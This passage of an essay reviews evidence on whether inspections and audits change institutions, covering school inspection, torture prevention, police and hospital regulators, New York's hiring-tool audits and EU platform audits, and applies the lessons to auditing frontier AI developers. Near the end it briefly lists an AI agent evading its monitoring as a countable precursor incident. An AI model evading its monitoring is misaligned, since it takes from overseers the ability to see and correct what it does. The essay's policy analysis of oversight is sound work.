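Ofsted treated the schools that narrowly failed rather leniently. It published the result, told them to revise their plans, and returned within months to check, but it didn't restrict how they operated. This is the best evidence that a public verdict and a return visit can change an institution without an order from anyone, though these schools also knew that Ofsted could move them into a more serious category if they didn't improve.

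### What an ordinary visit does

Both studies measure what happens when a school fails, and most schools pass. Researchers who looked at inspection more generally found much smaller effects:

- **England, 1990s.** Rosenthal (2000), in *The cost of regulation in education*, found that an Ofsted inspection slightly lowered a secondary school's exam results. His later analysis of 2,300 schools placed the drop in the year of the visit and found no gain the year after.
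- **The Netherlands, 1999–2002.** CPB's *Do school inspections improve primary school performance?* (2007) reports that scores rose by 2–3% of a standard deviation in the two years after a visit, with larger gains after more intensive inspections. The most reliable estimate, from schools that inspectors had chosen more or less at random, was similar but not statistically significant.
- **The Netherlands, 2010–22.** Dutch inspectors now step up their interventions when a school keeps missing its targets. Tinbergen Institute's *Does public oversight of schools reduce inequality in education?* (2024) describes evidence that this lifted failing schools above the minimum standard, and that their pupils later went on to higher levels of education.
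- **Sweden.** Norgren (2024), in *Towards Evidence-Based School Accountability in Sweden*, found negligible effects overall. Swedish inspectors mainly check whether schools obey the law, and they don't give ratings.

Norgren also cites a review of 30 years of research in which 58% of the estimated effects of school inspection were not statistically different from zero.

These results can be reconciled. Ofsted failed about 6% of schools in the years Hussain studied, and he found no effect on schools that passed. If failing an inspection raises scores by 0.1 standard deviations and passing does nothing, the average effect across all inspected schools is only 0.006 standard deviations, which is too small for almost any study to detect. The drop Rosenthal found may have come from teachers being distracted, since Ofsted's early inspections gave schools more than two months' notice and then brought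 in a large team for a week.

None of the studies can show what would happen if inspection didn't exist. A head teacher may keep a school in good order for years because an inspector might come, and this benefit reaches both schools that have just had a visit and schools still waiting for one. Allen and Burgess say they can't compare inspection with no inspection, because every school in England gets inspected.

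### Prisons and police cells

Richard Carver and Lisa Handley made the most ambitious attempt to measure whether visits reduce ill-treatment, in *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016). Researchers in 16 countries, including Turkey, Chile, Indonesia and the United Kingdom, scored how common torture was over 30 years and recorded which of more than 60 preventive measures were in place. They scored laws and practice separately.

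Carver and Handley found that what officials did after an arrest mattered most in preventing torture, and that good laws did little if officials ignored them. Torture was less common where police told the family promptly, let the detainee see a lawyer and a doctor, and didn't use secret places of detention. Prosecuting torturers had the second-largest effect. Visits by independent monitors had a smaller but measurable effect, and the researchers could detect no effect from complaints bodies.

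The order makes sense, because police often torture people in the first hours after arrest, when a visitor is unlikely to be there. But the study is much weaker evidence than the school experiments. Governments that want to stop torture tend to adopt several measures at once, so their effects are hard to separate. New monitors may also uncover previously hidden torture, which makes a country look worse as it starts to improve. The Association for the Prevention of Torture commissioned the research and had campaigned for the visiting system under OPCAT, so it had no obvious reason to want visits to come third.

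There seems to be no comparable study of whether British prison inspections make prisons safer. Inspectors count how many of their concerns a prison has dealt with, but that doesn't show how many the governor would have dealt with anyway.

### Police forces

The evidence on police inspection is even thinner. The best example of improvement is in crime recording. By the inspectors' own estimates, forces recorded about 80% of the crimes reported to them in 2014 and now record more than 90%. Inspectors kept returning to the subject, which probably made some difference. But they inspected every force, so there was no comparison group. The statistics regulator had also withdrawn its quality mark from the crime figures in January 2014, which gave forces another reason to improve. And better records don't necessarily mean less crime or fairer policing.

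The closest thing to a causal study comes from the United States, where the Justice Department investigates city police forces for patterns of illegal conduct. Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer found in *Policing the Police* (2020) that most investigations led to slightly less crime. But in five cities where an investigation followed a notorious case of police violence, they estimated almost 900 additional homicides over two years, probably because officers stopped fewer people. These investigations can end in a court order and are far more confrontational than a British inspection, so the result doesn't transfer directly. It does show that an inspected organisation may respond by doing less of its job.

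### What inspectors missed

Average effects also leave out the worst failures, in which inspectors didn't notice what was going on in places they were responsible for. Between 2005 and 2009, staff at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands left patients in soiled sheets and put water out of their reach. Receptionists with no clinical training decided which emergency patients were most urgent. The Healthcare Commission, which the CQC later replaced, relied heavily on hospitals' own declarations that they met its standards. In February 2008 another regulator, Monitor, gave the hospital's trust, Mid Staffordshire, the greater independence reserved for well-run NHS trusts.

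That spring, the Healthcare Commission began a full investigation because of the trust's high death rates and complaints from patients' relatives. It published a damning report in March 2009. The commission had missed the problem while it was relying on paperwork and exposed it once it investigated fully. Robert Francis, the lawyer who led a public inquiry into the scandal, reported in 2013 that regulators had also failed to share what they knew.

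At Winterbourne View, a private hospital near Bristol for people with learning disabilities, a senior nurse named Terry Bryan reported abuse to his managers and then to the CQC. The CQC didn't follow up his warning. The BBC sent a reporter to work there undercover, and in May 2011 it broadcast film of staff slapping, taunting and pinning down patients. Eleven staff members admitted offences, and six went to prison. The CQC acknowledged that it should have acted sooner.

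At Winterbourne View, the CQC needed someone to answer Bryan's warnings more than it needed longer visits. An AI inspectorate should likewise employ people to deal with warnings from developers' staff, and judge itself partly on how quickly those people reply.

### What inspection costs

A CQC inspection has an opportunity cost of £170,000 to £418,000 for an acute hospital trust, which could have used the same staff and money for other work. Inspecting 150 trusts once would cost them £25–63 million, on top of what the CQC spends. That is expensive for visits with no measurable effect on falls or bedsores, but it would be cheap if they prevented failures of care like those at Stafford Hospital.

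Some costs of inspection fall on individuals. The death of the head teacher Ruth Perry made it clear that the stress of inspection can be serious. Hussain, Scrutinio and Telhaj (2026) found that a school's rating substantially affects its head's salary and likelihood of leaving state education. This gives heads a strong reason to improve their schools, but it may also discourage good heads from taking over a school that is likely to fail. A low grade can also make a school worse if it drives away teachers and better-off families.

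*The Special Measures for Quality and Challenged Provider Regimes* evaluates the support and supervision that NHS hospitals receive after inspectors find serious problems. It concludes that such programmes may allow too little time for improvement, and that they are emotionally hard on staff.

Inspection can also pull effort away from whatever the inspectors don't check. In Norway, the only measure of sepsis care that tended to get worse was the share of patients who left the emergency department with adequate instructions for further treatment. Husabø and colleagues think this may be partly because the inspectors hadn't emphasised these instructions and hospitals didn't have to report on them. A developer with a fixed number of safety researchers could respond in the same way to an audit that covered biological weapons but not cyberattacks.

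### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, one of the first laws to require audits of algorithms. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the software for bias within the year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

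The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.7. Auditors calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. They don't have to check for discrimination by age or disability, or whether the tool is good at finding competent workers. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

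Few employers published anything. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody can say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The city's rules define this phrase narrowly, so an employer doesn't need an audit if its managers give the software's score no more weight than anything else. An employer with an embarrassing ratio therefore has a reason to decide that its managers work this way.

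Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that the law hadn't created an effective system, partly because it didn't clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors, software companies and employers had to settle these questions among themselves, and job applicants had no say. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed, since the employer and the software company might each hold part of it.

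The city mostly waited for complaints, but few applicants know that software rejected them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

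### Yearly audits of the large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers much bigger companies. Every platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok or Google Search, must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include removing illegal content, explaining its decisions to users, and assessing risks to elections and children. The companies published the first reports in late 2024.

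This law avoids several of New York's mistakes. The Commission publishes a list of the companies it covers, so a company can't decide for itself that it is exempt. An auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to say what it will change or justify doing nothing. The company may redact the public version of the report, but the Commission gets the whole thing. Illinois's law on AI audits doesn't guarantee state officials the full report.

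Vague standards remain a problem. For example, the Act requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" way, but doesn't specify whether "timely" means an hour or a week. Auditors have often had to start from the platform's own definition, so a platform that promises an answer in ten days and takes nine may look better than one that promises an answer in one day and takes two. Reasonable auditors can also disagree about how well a company has reduced a risk to elections, and their reports are hard to compare.

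It is too early to say whether the audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act make platforms safer. The first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, came from an investigation that the European Commission had opened two years earlier, before any audit report was public. The Commission ran that investigation itself, so the fine shows little about what the audits contributed.

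Both laws are poor guides to frontier AI. A hiring tool makes thousands of similar decisions, so an auditor can calculate a ratio from last year's records, but no such records exist for a model that might help someone make a virus. The question that let so many New York employers avoid audits also hardly arises for frontier developers, because there are few of them and Illinois identifies them by computing power and revenue. The European audits are a closer match, since they examine how a large company manages its risks. But much of what platforms do is visible to millions of users, who can notice when an auditor has missed something, while the dangerous behaviour of an unreleased model may be visible only to its developer.

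Undefined words cause trouble in AI auditing too. Illinois's first AI auditors will probably have to invent their own standards, much as New York's did.

### Catastrophes are too rare to count

AI audits are supposed to prevent events that have never happened, so researchers can't measure a decrease in them. If an assessor persuades a developer to cancel a dangerous release, the public sees only that the model didn't come out. Pollution inspections are much easier to evaluate because researchers can measure smoke, as they did in the Gujarat experiment.

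Suppose that each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that audits halve it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 4,700 years of data on audited developers and as many on unaudited ones. With three developers in each group, the study would take more than 1,500 years and include about 70 catastrophes.

A decade without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence that audits work, or that they are unnecessary. If six developers operated for ten years without one, those 60 developer-years would still be consistent with a yearly risk of about 5% per developer. At that level, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the six in the following year would be about 26%.

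Researchers can count less serious events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as an AI agent evading its monitoring, staff skipping a safety test before a release, or a known flaw going unfixed for a month. A developer may have hundreds of these in a year. But the Norwegian hospital study is a reason not to rely too heavily on these counts. Faster antibiotics ought to save lives, yet the study couldn't show that they had. The link between a skipped test and a catastrophe is much less well understood than the link between antibiotics and sepsis.

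The number of recorded incidents may also go up as a company gets safer. Crime appeared to rise when police recorded it better, and a good AI assessor will similarly find incidents that the company used to overlook. A separate team could avoid this problem by searching equally large random samples of transcripts before and after each audit, using the same definition of an incident.

Governments could learn more about the effect of a new kind of audit by randomising the order in which developers get it, as the Norwegian researchers did with hospitals. Developers still waiting would be the comparison group. With only six companies the estimate would be rough, and companies would probably copy each other's improvements before their own audits. But randomising the order would add almost nothing to the cost of audits that were already planned, and governments can only do it before every developer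 has been audited.
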